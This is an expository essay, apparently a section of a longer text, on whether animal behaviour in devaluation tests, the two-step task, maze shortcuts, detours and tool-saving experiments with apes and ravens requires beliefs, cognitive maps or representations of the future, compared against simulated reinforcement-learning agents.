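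The forecast can also fail when only a reward changes, because M depends on what the agent usually does. Suppose room 2 has always had a second door leading to a food C that the agent doesn't like, so the agent has never used that door after going right. Its forecast of visits to C after going right is therefore 0. If C becomes worth 20, the formula still gives going right a value of 1 × 1 + 0 × 20 = 1, so the agent still goes left. A planner would see that it could go right and then use the second door.

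In 2017, Ida Momennejad and colleagues compared the effects of changed rewards and changed routes in people. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, a later modelling paper, describes a design of this type. Participants first saw two sequences of three stimuli, each ending in a different reward. They then saw only the last two stimuli of each sequence, with the rewards swapped in the reward condition and the third stimuli swapped in the transition condition. Finally, participants said which of the two starting stimuli they preferred. Either swap makes the other starting stimulus the better one, but participants had not seen the starting stimuli since the swap.

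A pure planner should adapt equally well to both changes, whereas a pure successor agent should adapt only to the change in reward. Momennejad's participants revised their preferences in both conditions, but more often when the rewards had changed. A mixture of a successor representation and model-based planning explained this better than either alone.

This result is suggestive, but a planner could produce the same imbalance if it learned about sequences more slowly than about rewards. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, which used a related task with 130 low-risk drinkers, includes a simulation of such a planner, with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions.

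Those rates strongly affect what the planner does in the hallway. If the two foods swap values, a single taste of each moves A from 10 to 1.9 and B from 1 to 9.1, and the planner switches immediately. If the rooms swap foods instead, then after one visit to each room the planner still gives room 1 a 0.7 probability of leading to A. It values left at 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 7.3 and right at 3.7, so it keeps going left. It switches after the second visit, when left falls to 5.41 and right rises to 5.59. An experimenter who tested it after one visit to each room would therefore see the same choice that the successor representation predicts. To tell the two apart, the experimenter has to keep showing the agent the inside of the rooms until a slow planner would have switched, because a successor agent won't switch until it travels from the hallway again.

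### Passing for a planner in the two-step task

A devaluation experiment gives only one good test per animal, since the animal soon learns that pressing the lever no longer brings a reward. Many researchers have therefore turned to the two-step task, which can distinguish planning from model-free learning over hundreds of trials. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) examined the task in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* by simulating agents whose workings they knew.

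In the original version, a subject chooses between two buttons. The left button usually leads to a green screen and the right button to a yellow one, but on a random 30% of trials the screens are swapped. On either screen the subject chooses again between two options, and each option pays off with a probability that drifts between 25% and 75%.

Suppose that the subject presses left, lands on the yellow screen by a rare transition, and wins. A model-free learner becomes more likely to press left again because it won after pressing left. A planner learns that the yellow screen is rewarding and becomes more likely to press right, since the right button usually leads there. The model-free learner's tendency to repeat a choice therefore depends only on whether it won, while the planner's depends on the combination of winning and the kind of transition. Morris and Cushman (2019) note in *Model-Free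 RL or Action Sequences?* that people consistently show a mixture of both patterns.

Akam and colleagues found that planning barely helps in this version. With the best possible settings, their planner won 55.7% of trials and their simple model-free agent won 55.8%, against 50% for choosing at random. People cooperate if someone explains the task, but animals tend to fall back on an easier strategy, such as always making the same choice. So the researchers also studied a simplified version, in which rare transitions happen 20% of the time and each screen has a single option. One screen gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swap occasionally. In the simplified version, the planner won 64.9% of the time and the model-free agent 59.4%.

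However, in the simplified version the plain model-free agent also began to show the planner's pattern, although it did not use the type of transition. This was a statistical side effect. When the agent made the better choice, it usually already had a strong preference for it, and the better choice led more often to a common transition followed by a win, or a rare transition followed by a loss. The agent was therefore more likely to repeat its choice after these trials because of its existing preference. Adding a term to the analysis for whether the choice was the better one removed the effect.

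The correction did not detect another agent that imitates planning, which Akam and colleagues call "reward-as-cue". This agent treats the result of the last trial (a win on green, a loss on green, a win on yellow or a loss on yellow) as part of its present situation, and it learns ordinary model-free values for both buttons in each of these four situations. It ends up with fixed habits of pressing left after a win on green or a loss on yellow, and right after a win on yellow or a loss on green. A planner would tend to do the same, but this agent has no record of where the buttons lead. A closer look at the sequence of choices does distinguish the two, because only the last trial affects what this agent does, while a trial's influence on the planner fades gradually.

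Even that difference disappears with the "latent-state" agent, which assumes that one screen is currently the good one and updates the probability that it is green or yellow. Starting from 50%, a win on green raises the probability that green is the good screen to 80%, and another win raises it to about 94% (ignoring the small chance that the screens have just switched). The agent then follows a fixed rule, pressing left if green is probably good and right if yellow is. It earned about as much as the planner, and its choices looked very similar on every summary the researchers used. They could tell the two apart only by fitting each agent's full mathematical model to the data and comparing the fits. This worked because the agent that produced the data was always among the candidates, which nobody can guarantee with a real animal.

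Planners can also look like model-free learners. Morris and Cushman describe a person who plans whole sequences, such as "left, then left again", and carries them out without paying attention to the screen in between. If the sequence wins after a rare transition, the person repeats it, because they have learned only that it won. This looks like model-free learning even though the person chose the sequence by considering its outcome. Morris and Cushman changed the payoffs from win-or-nothing to a range from −5 to 5, which makes it possible to distinguish planned sequences from model-free learning. In two experiments, people showed signs of both planned sequences and genuine model-free learning.

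The imitators in the two-step task cast only limited doubt on the devaluation test. The reward-as-cue agent needs long practice in which wins on green are followed by better results on the left button, but a rat in the devaluation test has never practised pressing for a food that disgusts it. A model-free learner can only have suitable habits for situations it has already acted in, so an experimenter who wants to exclude this kind of imitation should make the change new to the animal and test the animal immediately. Tests that repeat the same kinds of change hundreds of times don't exclude it.

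The latent-state agent is also an odd example of behaviour without belief, because its probability that green is the good screen stands for a hidden condition of the world, guides its choices and can be wrong. The belief it lacks is that the left button leads to green.

### Free rewards and the time between trials

Heyes and Dickinson's belief criterion calls for contingency degradation. In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) tested whether value learning can explain the effect of free rewards. They used a smell that signals water, whereas Heyes and Dickinson's criterion concerns an action.

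Thirty mice learned that water followed odour A 75% of the time and never followed odour B. Other trials had no odour and no water. The mice began to lick in anticipation after odour A. For one group, the researchers then gave free water on 75% of the trials with no odour. Water still followed odour A 75% of the time, but it had become much more likely without odour A, so ΔP, the difference that odour A makes to the chance of water, fell from 0.75 to 0.25. Over five sessions, these mice licked less and less after odour A.

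Another group got the same extra water, but a third odour announced it. ΔP fell to 0.25 for them too, but they kept licking after odour A as before. This rules out the explanation that the mice had simply had enough water, and shows that they were not tracking ΔP.

Qian's team also recorded signals from dopamine neurons, because their activity resembles the error in the model-free update rule. When odour A comes on, that error is the value of the period after the odour minus the value of the moment before it. A learner that has no states for the time between trials gives that earlier moment a value of zero, so free water does not change the error and the model fails. A learner with a perfect clock also fails, because it predicts that announced water weakens the response to odour A as much as unannounced water does.

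The best model has two states between trials. In one the mouse has some time to wait, and in the other the next trial is about to begin. The mouse can't observe which state it is in, so it assigns a probability to each, and the probability that the next trial is near grows as time passes. When free water can arrive at any moment, the value the mouse expects just before odour A is already high, so the odour adds less to it. When another odour always comes before the extra water, the mouse still has to wait for the water after that odour, so the value it expects before odour A rises much less.

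The licking supports this. In the group with free water, the mice stopped licking after odour B, which signalled that no water was coming on that trial, and then slowly started again as the next trial approached.

Qian and colleagues designed those two states by hand, so they also trained small neural networks, with at most 50 internal units, to predict value from the odours and rewards alone. The networks reproduced the main results. The researchers could also decode something like the two probabilities from the larger networks' internal activity, although they hadn't trained the networks to represent them.

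So value learning can explain an effect of contingency degradation if it starts from the right states. It is less clear how well this explanation applies to rats pressing levers. When rats have two actions that earn two different foods, giving them one of the foods for free mainly reduces the action that earns that food. A learner with a single kind of value would expect more before both actions, so it should perform both less often. To show the selective effect, it would need to keep a separate value for each food, which would again mean storing something about which action brings which food.

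### Is a stored forecast already a belief?

The same requirement applies to any mechanism that passes the devaluation test. Suppose some rats earn pellets on the left lever and sugar water on the right, others earn them the other way round, and all the rats like both equally. If the pellets are then spoiled for all the rats, and every rat avoids the lever that used to give it pellets, the two groups must differ internally in a way that depends on which lever gave which food. A mechanism that stored only how good each lever was would be in the same state in both groups, so it could not send them to opposite levers.

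A strictly procedural mechanism therefore can't pass the devaluation test. A successor representation can pass only because it isn't purely procedural. Whether it also gives the rat a belief depends on how much a state has to do to count as one.

In *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, the philosopher David Spurrett argues that preferences could have evolved before anything like belief. Spurrett offers model-free learners as an example of preference without belief, because they rank their actions without representing how the world works. By the philosopher Kim Sterelny's standard, which Spurrett adopts, a "belief-like" state lasts, draws on several sources of information, and can help determine more than one behaviour. A cockroach that runs whenever air hits the hairs on its head has no such state, because one cue triggers one response.

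A plain table of action values doesn't meet this standard, but the successor representation comes much closer. The forecast that food A follows going left can lead the agent to go left when it wants A and right when it doesn't, and would be just as useful if the agent began to want something in room 1. Spurrett also warns that some supposedly model-free systems have epistemic resources that nobody counts. A chess program, for example, may receive the complete state of the board without having to find out where the pieces are. This warning applies to the best model of Qian's mice, which learns values by the model-free rule but succeeds because it uses probabilities about an unobserved state of the world.

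Many psychologists would still call these mechanisms associative, and take that to mean they involve no beliefs. Papineau and Heyes reject this contrast in *Rational or associative?*, and their argument includes a devaluation test. They start from a 1998 experiment in which quail watched another quail work a lever with its beak or its feet. The observers copied the method only if they had seen it earn food. One natural explanation is that they wanted food and believed that pecking, for instance, would get it. Another is that seeing another bird eat is itself rewarding to a quail, and this simply strengthened an urge to peck at the lever.

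Papineau and Heyes suggest letting the birds see pecking earn one food and stepping earn another, then feeding them one of the foods until they have had enough. An urge to peck carries no information about food, so this feeding should not change it. But if the birds did avoid the action that had earned that food, this would not prove that they were reasoning, because an association between each action and its food would have the same effect.

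They add that it is natural to describe such an association as having content. An animal that has learned the association carries the information that a particular action in a particular place leads to a particular food. The biological purpose of this kind of learning is to produce the association when the action does lead to the food. The information combines with the animal's drive for the food to produce the action, much as a belief combines with a desire. The successor agent's formula even has separate terms for the two, with M for what follows from the action and R for how much the agent wants it.

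If that is right, "associative" describes how an animal acquires and processes information, and an associative process can still involve representations. It would also be a mistake to prefer an explanation just because it is associative. In *Simple minds*, Heyes calls this mistake "simple-mindedness" and also describes the opposite mistake, which is not considering associative learning at all.

A critic of the successor agent can make a better argument than calling it "associative". After the foods in the rooms are swapped, the agent's table records that going left leads to room 1 and that room 1 leads to food B. But it also still records that going left leads to food A, and the agent acts on that. Someone with ordinary beliefs would infer from the first two that going left now leads to food B, and would give up the third. Papineau and Heyes describe a similar limit in animals that associate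 the sight of another animal's action with its reward. The animal has the information, but "in the wrong place to influence behaviour".

This limitation is serious, but it probably doesn't disqualify the agent. The people in Momennejad's experiment sometimes failed in the same way to combine what they had learned, and no one concludes that they had no beliefs about the sequences. Papineau and Heyes point out that any real animal is limited in the inferences it can draw, so unlimited inference can't be the standard. In *Conceptual representations in goal-directed decision making*, Shea, Krug and Tobler (2008) distinguish conceptual representations, which are built out of reusable parts, from representations that have no such parts. The successor agent's forecast for going left is of the second kind, because it has no separate part for the step from room 1 to the food that the agent could replace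 when it learns something new about room 1.

The forecast counts as a representational belief under the definition used here, because it stands for what follows from going left, the agent uses it together with what it wants, and it is false after the swap. Philosophers who reserve the word "belief" for states that an agent can take apart and recombine will disagree. Passing the devaluation test gives them no reason to change their minds, since the successor agent passes it too. A more relevant test for them is whether an animal changes its choice in the hallway after learning only that room 1 now leads somewhere else.

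## Does finding its way show that an animal has a map?

Long before the successor representation was formulated, psychologists were testing, mostly with mazes, whether animals can combine separately learned facts about a route. If a rat has only ever reached its food by one route, finds that route blocked, and picks a more direct one it has never tried, it seems to know where the food is as well as which turns to make. Tolman called this kind of knowledge a cognitive map. The term now usually means an inner record of places and their spatial relations that doesn't depend on the animal's current location.

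### The sunburst maze

In 1946 Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish trained 56 female rats to cross a table and enter a runway on the far side. The runway turned left, then right, then right again, and led to food well off to the right of the table. A lamp behind the food shone down the last stretch and was the only light in the room. After each rat had made five full runs, the researchers removed the food, blocked the runway just beyond the table, and attached 18 straight paths that fanned out from the table. Path 6 led almost exactly to where the food had been.

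Of the 53 rats that ran to the end of a path, 19 took path 6. Nine took path 1, at the right-hand edge of the fan, and rats took the other paths about as often as expected by chance. A rat that had only learned to run ahead, turn left and then turn right twice would have no reason to prefer path 6. Tolman's team concluded that the rats had learned where the food was, expected to find it there, and worked out which path led straight to it.

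Tolman popularised the experiment in a 1948 article, which psychologists and philosophers now read as a claim about representations in the rat's head. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that they misread it. Delmore thinks Tolman used "map" as a metaphor for the factors that come between stimulus and response. Tolman applied the metaphor to racism and war in the same article, and hardly mentioned maps in his work over the next twelve years. Delmore may well be right about what Tolman meant, but that doesn't affect what the rats knew.

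The rats could have reached path 6 without a map by heading for the lamp. Tolman's team answered that the lamp's reflector kept the rats from seeing it head-on from any of the new paths, and that a rat drawn to the light should have chosen paths 5 and 7 nearly as often. But every rat explored several paths before committing to one, which took three and a half minutes on average. A rat could have used that time to search for the path where the light looked most like it had in training.

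It is also hard to tell how many rats were repeating a turn. The first turn in training was to the left, so a rat that repeated it would end up on the left side of the fan. The room was too small for the six leftmost paths to be full length, and when a rat chose one of them, the researchers did not count the choice and let the rat choose again. The published results therefore leave out the choices that would best fit a learned turn.

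### Eighty years of replications

*Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) reviews 13 published studies that used the maze. Counting the original, these contain 47 experiments on rats, squirrel monkeys and people. For each experiment, the review records which kind of path the subjects chose most often, provided they chose it more often than chance would predict.

| Preferred path | Share of experiments |
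| --- | --- |
| Next to the blocked training route | 32% |
| No preference | 26% |
| Shortcut to the goal | 17% |
| A path with nothing special about it | 13% |
| Outermost path | 6% |
| Path picked out by a light or other cue | 6% |

Even 17% is a high estimate, because Duvelle and Grieves counted a tie between the shortcut and another path as a success. One success came from a group of four blind rats, and others came from people in virtual mazes, whose choices depended heavily on where the light was.

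The light is a poor explanation for what rats do. Two teams copied Tolman's apparatus closely and moved the lamp, and the rats did not follow it. Another team built a circular version, with the food and the light on one side of the table and the training route leaving from the other. Most of those rats took a path next to the old route, directly away from both food and light.

Nobody knows what made Tolman's rats different. They came from strains bred for good or bad maze learning, and they had already spent 18 days in another maze. Scent trails may have remained on the paths. A year later, Ritchie found that rats in the same laboratory steered towards their home cages, and the cages may have been in the sunburst room too. Duvelle and Grieves list these and other problems but do not think any one of them explains the result, because rats in replications with many of the same features did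 not take shortcuts.

The most common preference, for a path next to the old route, does not require a map. A rat that has learned to run in a certain direction from the table will take the open path closest to that direction. The rats do not seem to have used the cleverer strategy of trying to rejoin the old runway beyond the block. In most versions of the maze, only one of the two neighbouring paths was likely to cross the runway, and across the experiments the subjects did not favour that path.

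The brain studies provide no better evidence of a map. In 1979 Harley damaged the hippocampus, a brain region important for spatial memory, in some rats before training and in others after it. Those damaged before training scattered their choices over all the paths, while those damaged after training still took the shortcut more often than chance. This could mean that rats need the hippocampus to build a map but not to use it, but the shortcut was also one of the two paths next to the old route, so the rats may just have been choosing a path close to that route. In a second group of healthy rats, most took the other neighbouring path, and more than 90% of the 126 control rats took one neighbour or the other.

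Muir and Taube recorded head-direction cells, which fire when an animal's head points a particular way. The cells' preferred directions had shifted by less than 1° on average since training, so the rats had kept their bearings. Even so, the four rats took the shortcut first in only one of 16 tests.

But failing in this maze is no better as evidence that an animal *lacks* a map. In *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, Wilson and Wilson (2018) had 60 people walk to a goal seven times in a virtual version of the maze. In the test, people who had no light over the goal did not favour the shortcut, while those who had one were more likely to take it. Yet the group with the light was no better at pointing towards the goal afterwards, and participants drew reasonably accurate plans of the maze whichever path they had taken. Those who missed the shortcut had the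 knowledge but didn't use it, perhaps because the altered maze looked so unfamiliar. The same may be true of a rat that fails, but researchers can't check by asking it to draw a plan.

Duvelle and Grieves conclude that the sunburst maze is a poor test for cognitive maps, but they think there is better evidence for such maps elsewhere.

### Learning a maze without a reward

Tolman's laboratory also studied what rats learn without a reward. In experiments published in 1929 and 1930, rats explored a maze for several days without food. When the researchers then put food at the end, these rats did better than rats that were new to the maze and found food there from the start. Psychologists call this latent learning, because the learning does not show until the animal has a use for it. In *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, Piray and Daw (2021) describe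 a related experiment in which rats first foraged in a maze with two end boxes and then got a shock in one of them. On their next run they avoided the path to that box.

A plain model-free learner gains nothing from exploring an empty maze, because without rewards its stored values all stay at zero. A successor agent can still learn which places follow which. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* tests such an agent in simulation. The agent first moved through a maze at random, and the researchers then placed it at the food several times without letting it travel there. When returned to the start, it took the shortest route on its first attempt.

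The same agent failed a detour task, in which the researchers put a barrier across its usual route. They placed it next to the barrier, where it learned that the way was closed. Back at the start, it still headed for the barrier, just as the successor agent in the hallway kept going left after the two rooms had swapped foods. No choice of learning rates fixes this. Latent learning is therefore evidence of more than a habit, but a stored forecast is enough to explain it.

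Some evidence even suggests that a forecast explains the rats' behaviour better than a neutral plan of the maze would. A successor agent's forecast depends on how the agent usually moves, so the way it explores should affect how useful its knowledge is later. In a 1946 experiment, rats learned faster if their unrewarded trials had always ended where food would later be than if the experimenters had removed them from wherever they were in the maze. In a 1982 experiment, rats that had first got to know the wrong place in a water tank were slower at first to find the right one than rats new to the tank, but soon became faster.

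Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026), in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, reproduced much of this pattern. Their simulated agents explored for 50 trials without a reward, then had 50 trials with one. Agents whose exploration had always ended at the future goal learned fastest. Agents that had explored without a fixed end point, or had always ended at the wrong place, learned more slowly but still faster than agents with no exploration. Ending at the goal had raised the agents' forecast of reaching it, even from far away. A comparison agent that learned by replaying past experience, without a successor representation, did not show these differences.

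One-way doors had a similar effect. They stopped the agent from doubling back, so its forecast was of places further along the maze. A successor agent that had explored with the doors could later master the maze without them when each trial was limited to 500 steps, while agents that had never had doors failed under the same limit.

This is suggestive, but the simulated agents learned poorly unless they replayed moves from the goal to itself, which inflated their forecast of being there. A rat with a map might also show the 1946 effect because it best remembers the place where its trials kept ending. Menezes and colleagues acknowledge that their agent does not store which place each move leads to, so it is hard to see how it could compare several routes.

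### Shortcuts without maps in bees and ants

Biologists have argued for decades about whether insects have cognitive maps. Dhein (2023), in *The cognitive map debate in insects*, notes that the hypothesis is much better established for mammals. In 1986 James Gould reported that honeybees flew a new shortcut between two feeding sites. Other teams either could not reproduce this result or reproduced it only when bees at one site could see prominent landmarks at the other.

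To show that a shortcut comes from a map, an experimenter has to exclude three simpler explanations. The animal may have travelled the route before, which is hard to rule out in the wild. It may have kept track of its own movements. Or it may have recognised a familiar landmark from a new angle, gone straight to it, and taken its usual route from there. In 1973 Emil Menzel carried chimpanzees around a familiar enclosure while an experimenter hid food, and the chimpanzees later collected the food by direct routes instead of retracing the walk. This took an impressive memory, but they could have been heading for familiar landmarks near each hiding place. As of 2018, Wilson and Wilson knew of no unequivocal case in which an animal must have combined its knowledge of separate routes to find a shortcut.

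Keeping track of one's own movements is called path integration. An ant that walks 3 metres east and then 4 metres north is 5 metres from its nest, and it can run straight back over ground it has never crossed. It needs only a running total,

home = −(d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

where each d is one stretch of the outward journey, with its length and direction. Desert ants measure length partly by their steps. When researchers glued stilts to the legs of ants that had just reached food, the ants took longer strides and ran past the nest on the way home.

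An ant on stilts misjudges where its nest is and acts on the error. Its running total is therefore a representation under the definition used here, but it is a very poor map because it records only one place.

Insects also remember how their surroundings look from particular spots, and they may store a direction of travel with each view. Such memories can produce new shortcuts. Suppose a bee remembers that one feeding site is 300 metres north of the hive and another is 400 metres east. Subtracting the first vector from the second gives the course from the first site to the second, which is 400 metres east and 300 metres south, or 500 metres in a straight line. The bee needs no record of what lies in between. Cruse and Wehner (2011), in *No Need for a Cognitive Map*, simulated a network that keeps such memories in separate parts, with no overall map, and it reproduced map-like behaviour seen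 in honeybees. A sceptic could answer that two stored locations and a way of subtracting them already amount to a small map.

In 2014 James Cheeseman and colleagues tested one version of the idea that bees rely on remembered views, in which bees store each view with a homeward direction relative to the sun. Bees steer by the sun and need an internal clock to allow for its movement across the sky. The researchers shifted the bees' clocks with a general anaesthetic and released them away from the hive. The bees first set off in the wrong direction, but once they had discovered the mistake, they flew home as quickly and accurately as bees with normal clocks. If they had been using directions stored relative to the sun, this second flight should have gone wrong as well. Cheeseman's team took the result as proof that bees have a map.

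Allen Cheung and colleagues replied that the bees could have used the landscape to find their way home, which an anaesthetic does not change. They seem to be right. The experiment is good evidence against home directions tied to the sun, but not against ones tied to the skyline. Latent learning does not show that insects have a map either, since Clement (2023), in *Visual navigation in ants*, describes it in ants "without map-like representation of space".

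### Navigating without representing anything

Both sides of the insect dispute accept that the animal stores something about where things are. The philosopher Bas van Woerkum thinks even this is unnecessary. *Animal navigation without mental representation* (van Woerkum, 2023) questions the common assumption that animals sense too little to find their way without a rich inner model. Van Woerkum's thesis, *Ecologies of Animal Minds* (van Woerkum-Rooker, 2024), sets out an alternative based on James Gibson's work on perception.

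Someone who walks through a town sees one stretch of street at a time, and a new stretch comes into view at each corner. The order in which the stretches appear is unique to the route. Harry Heft showed people films of a route and then had them find their way along it. People who had seen only the transitions between views did better than people who had seen only the stretches between transitions. According to van Woerkum, the walker learns to notice this order while moving and does not have to consult a map of it.

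Albatrosses may navigate in a similar way by smell. Plankton give off a sea-like odour that is stronger above underwater mountains, so a bird crossing the ocean passes through stretches where the smell strengthens, holds steady or weakens. With practice it can learn the sequence that leads to a feeding ground. It need not represent the feeding ground in advance, because a short trip it already knows becomes the first part of a longer one, and each change in the smell prompts the next stage. Van Woerkum adds that map-like thinking may come from the human practice of making maps, in which case we are wrong to look for it in birds.

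This is a good reason not to assume that an animal has a map whenever it travels a long way, but it is less convincing as an argument against representation. An experienced albatross and a young one can smell the same patch of sea, and only the experienced bird turns towards the fish beyond it. The difference must lie in what the birds have retained. For a fixed route, this could be a chain of habits, with each smell triggering the next stretch of flight, but that does not explain how an animal gets home from somewhere it has never been.

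The philosopher Michael Rescorla's best example is a study of Egyptian fruit bats, which van Woerkum-Rooker also discusses. Researchers carried the bats in a cloth bag to a large crater 44 kilometres outside their normal range. The bats were disoriented at first, but then flew back to their home cave or to a familiar feeding site, depending on whether they were hungry. They had no learned sequence to follow from the crater, and they could not track their movements while in the bag. Rescorla concludes that the bats had a map in a loose sense, meaning a representation of some of the geometry of their surroundings, which need not be laid out like a paper map.

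The bats might have found their way without a map, by flying towards something familiar that they could see in the distance once they were above the rim of the crater. But a hungry bat and a well-fed one would still have to respond differently to the same view, so each bat would need to have stored which way led to food and which led home. That information combines with what the bat wants, as the rat's information about levers combines with what the rat wants in the devaluation test.

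### The detour a forecast gets wrong

The bats might need only a landmark for each destination. The behaviour of rats in an older experiment is harder to explain unless they had a record of how places connect. In 1930 Tolman and Honzik gave rats a short, a medium and a long path to food. The short and medium paths shared their last stretch, which the researchers then blocked. Rats that ran into the block on the short path went back and mostly took the long path, although they normally preferred the medium path to the long one.

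Suppose the paths take 3, 5 and 8 steps, the food is worth 10, and each step away from the food multiplies its value by 0.9. A successor agent values the short path at 10 × 0.9³ = 7.3, the medium path at 5.9 and the long path at 4.3. After enough encounters with the block, it values the short path less. But it hasn't been down the medium path since the change, so it still values that path at 5.9 and tries it next. An agent with only habits would do the same, because the medium path has always been its second choice. To skip the medium path, a rat has to use what it learned on the short path to change what it expects of the medium one, which requires some record that both paths run through the same place.

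The simulated agents that pass detour tasks all have information of this kind. One of the agents in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* stores where each single step leads and works out a new forecast whenever it has to choose. Another stores its past moves and replays them between trials to bring its forecast up to date. Piray and Daw designed an agent that stores how close every place is to every other, assuming that it wanders by some default rule. When a barrier appears, it repairs this table by adding a correction,

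M = M_old + M_barrier

which it can compute cheaply from the old table and the few steps that have changed.

Piray and Daw note that people and animals often solve detours. But the evidence from the 1930 rats is old, and Duvelle and Grieves mention that critics have found problems with that experiment like those with the sunburst maze. For example, a rat on an open runway might see that the block closes both paths. Also, none of the three agents needs to know distances in metres or compass directions, so solving a detour would not show that a rat has a geometric map. But if a rat skips the medium path when it could not have seen that the path is closed, the rat has a record of what leads where, and that record can be false. A purely procedural mechanism would not have led the rat to the long path.

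## Does planning for the future require representing it?

The rats in the detour experiment were already hungry, and the path they chose led straight to the food. A more demanding kind of planning involves acting now for something that will matter only later. The psychologist Endel Tulving based a test of this on an Estonian folktale, in which a girl dreams that she can't eat the dessert at a party because she has no spoon. The next night she takes a spoon to bed. To pass the "spoon test", an animal that has seen a task must collect the right tool somewhere else and keep it for later use. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness*, a review of research on crows and their relatives, holds that passing requires the animal to represent possible future situations.

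### Apes with tools and ravens with tokens

Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call reported such a test in *Apes save tools for future use* (2006). Bonobos and orangutans first learned to get grapes out of a container by pushing a plastic tube into a slot. In the test, each ape could see the container behind a Plexiglas panel, and could take away the tube or any of three useless objects. After the ape left the room, the researchers removed whatever it had not taken. When the ape returned an hour later, the panel was gone.

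According to Science News' *Mental Leap*, the six apes succeeded on 7 of 16 trials on average, but one succeeded 15 times and another only twice. The best bonobo and the best orangutan then repeated the test with a 14-hour overnight wait and brought the right tool about half the time. In a third experiment, the apes chose a hook for a different task when they could not see the apparatus.

The psychologist Daniel Povinelli told Science News that the apes need not have been thinking about the task ahead. They had practised with the tube but had no experience of the other objects. Most also didn't bring the tube back consistently until halfway through the experiment, as Povinelli would expect if they were gradually learning to associate it with grapes.

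In 2017, Kabadayi and Osvath tried to answer doubts of this kind in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*. They tested five ravens, four per task, on two tasks that ravens don't perform in the wild. In one task, the bird used a stone to open a box containing food. In the other, it traded a token to an experimenter for food, which it had practised 35 times. The birds could also learn that certain other objects were useless.

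Before the first test, each raven had no stone when it saw the baited box, or no token when the experimenter asked for one. An hour later, in a different place, it chose from a tray holding the stone or token and three useless objects. The box or the experimenter appeared only after a further wait. In some experiments, the tray also held food that the raven could eat at once but liked less than the food it could get later.

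| Experiment | Chose the stone | Chose the token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15-minute wait | 89% | 99% |
| 17-hour wait | 94% | 100% |
| 15-minute wait, small food on the tray | 74% | 73% |
| No wait, small food on the tray | 100% | 100% |

The ravens usually later used what they had chosen. In the first experiment, they chose the stone and opened the box with it on 79% of trials. When the tray held the small food reward but no stone or token, they always took the food.

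Kabadayi and Osvath emphasise the first trials, before any raven had learned that saving an object led to a reward. All eight first choices were correct, and the ravens later used the object in six of those trials. Kabadayi and Osvath also point out that the ravens took the small food about a quarter of the time with a 15-minute wait, and never with no wait. They argue that the wait should have made no difference if the ravens merely found the token attractive in itself.

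### How a stone becomes worth picking up

Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, simulated both studies with a learner that cannot imagine the future. It stores a value w(S) for each stimulus S, and a value v(S→B) for responding to S with behaviour B. Suppose the animal meets S, does B, and then meets S′. The two values change by

Δw(S) = α[u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)]

Δv(S→B) = α[u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S→B)]

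Here α is the learning rate and u is a stimulus's inborn value, which is high for food and zero for a stone. This is essentially the model-free rule from the hallway example, so the learner has no record of what the stone leads to.

In practice with the stone, a raven sees the stone, picks it up, comes to the box, puts the stone in and gets food. Lind sets the learning rate, α, at 0.2 and the value of the food at 6. If the box starts with no value, the first trial raises its value to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. The stone gains nothing yet, because the box had no value when the raven reached it. On the second trial the stone leads to a box worth 1.2, so the stone gains value too, and picking it up becomes more attractive over further trials. Psychologists call this conditioned reinforcement. Animal trainers use it when they teach a rabbit to work for a click that has often come before food.

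Every action in Lind's simulation starts with a value of 1. After eight practice trials, picking up the stone is worth about 3.1, while five fruitless attempts reduce the value of picking up a useless object to about 0.3. The learner chooses each option with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its value. Leaving out the small cost that Lind attaches to each action, and the option of doing nothing, the chance that it picks the stone from the tray is

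P(stone) = e^3.1 / (e^3.1 + 3e^0.3) ≈ 0.85

The learner would therefore usually succeed on its first trial, without ever having saved a stone. With 35 practice trials, the same calculation gives about a 99% chance of choosing the token, and the real ravens chose it 143 times out of 144. First-trial success is good evidence that the ravens didn't learn to choose correctly during the test, but they could have learned to do so during the practice trials.

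The learner can also reproduce the effect of the wait. When there is a wait, picking up the token brings nothing at first, and the food comes only when the raven takes up the token again later, so only every second encounter with the token is rewarded. Without the wait, every correct choice leads directly to food, so the token's value rises. The learner needs no information about how far off the food is. Kabadayi and Osvath's argument works only if the token is equally attractive across experiments.

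Lind ran 500 simulated animals through each procedure. As in the real studies, the simulated ravens did better than the simulated apes, because they had more practice and had learned that the other objects were useless. The apes improved over the first two experiments and got worse when the hook replaced the tube. The ravens did less well when there was small food on the tray and a wait, then became nearly perfect when the wait was removed. When Lind removed the stimulus values and kept only the response values, the simulated animals never learned to pick up the tool and took the small food more and more often, so a plain stimulus-response habit doesn't explain the results.

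The match is poorer elsewhere. The simulated ravens chose the stone less often than the real ones did. Lind suggests the real ravens had a head start because they were hand-raised and used to handling objects. When the choice was between a token and the small food, the simulation predicted that ravens would almost never take the food, but the real ones took it on 15 of 56 trials. Lind acknowledges that their performance fell further than the simulation predicted, but still counts their self-control among the results it explains, which seems generous.

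Lind's simulation fits worst with an experiment that Mulcahy and Call designed to exclude an explanation like Lind's. An ape that brought the hook back found food waiting and didn't have to use the hook. If apes carry a hook only because they associate it with food, they should have kept bringing it. They brought it on 2 of 16 trials, fewer than in the simulation, and two of the four apes never tried. Lind replies that the connection may have been hard to learn, because the apes picked up the hook long before they got the food and didn't use it to get the food. With so few animals, the result favours planning only slightly.

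The answer also depends on what "planning" means. *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly* (Osvath and Kabadayi, 2018) defines flexible planning as making decisions about a future the animal can't currently perceive, in a kind of task for which it has no predisposition. Lind points out that the simulated animals meet this definition. If planning is only that, it doesn't require representing the future.

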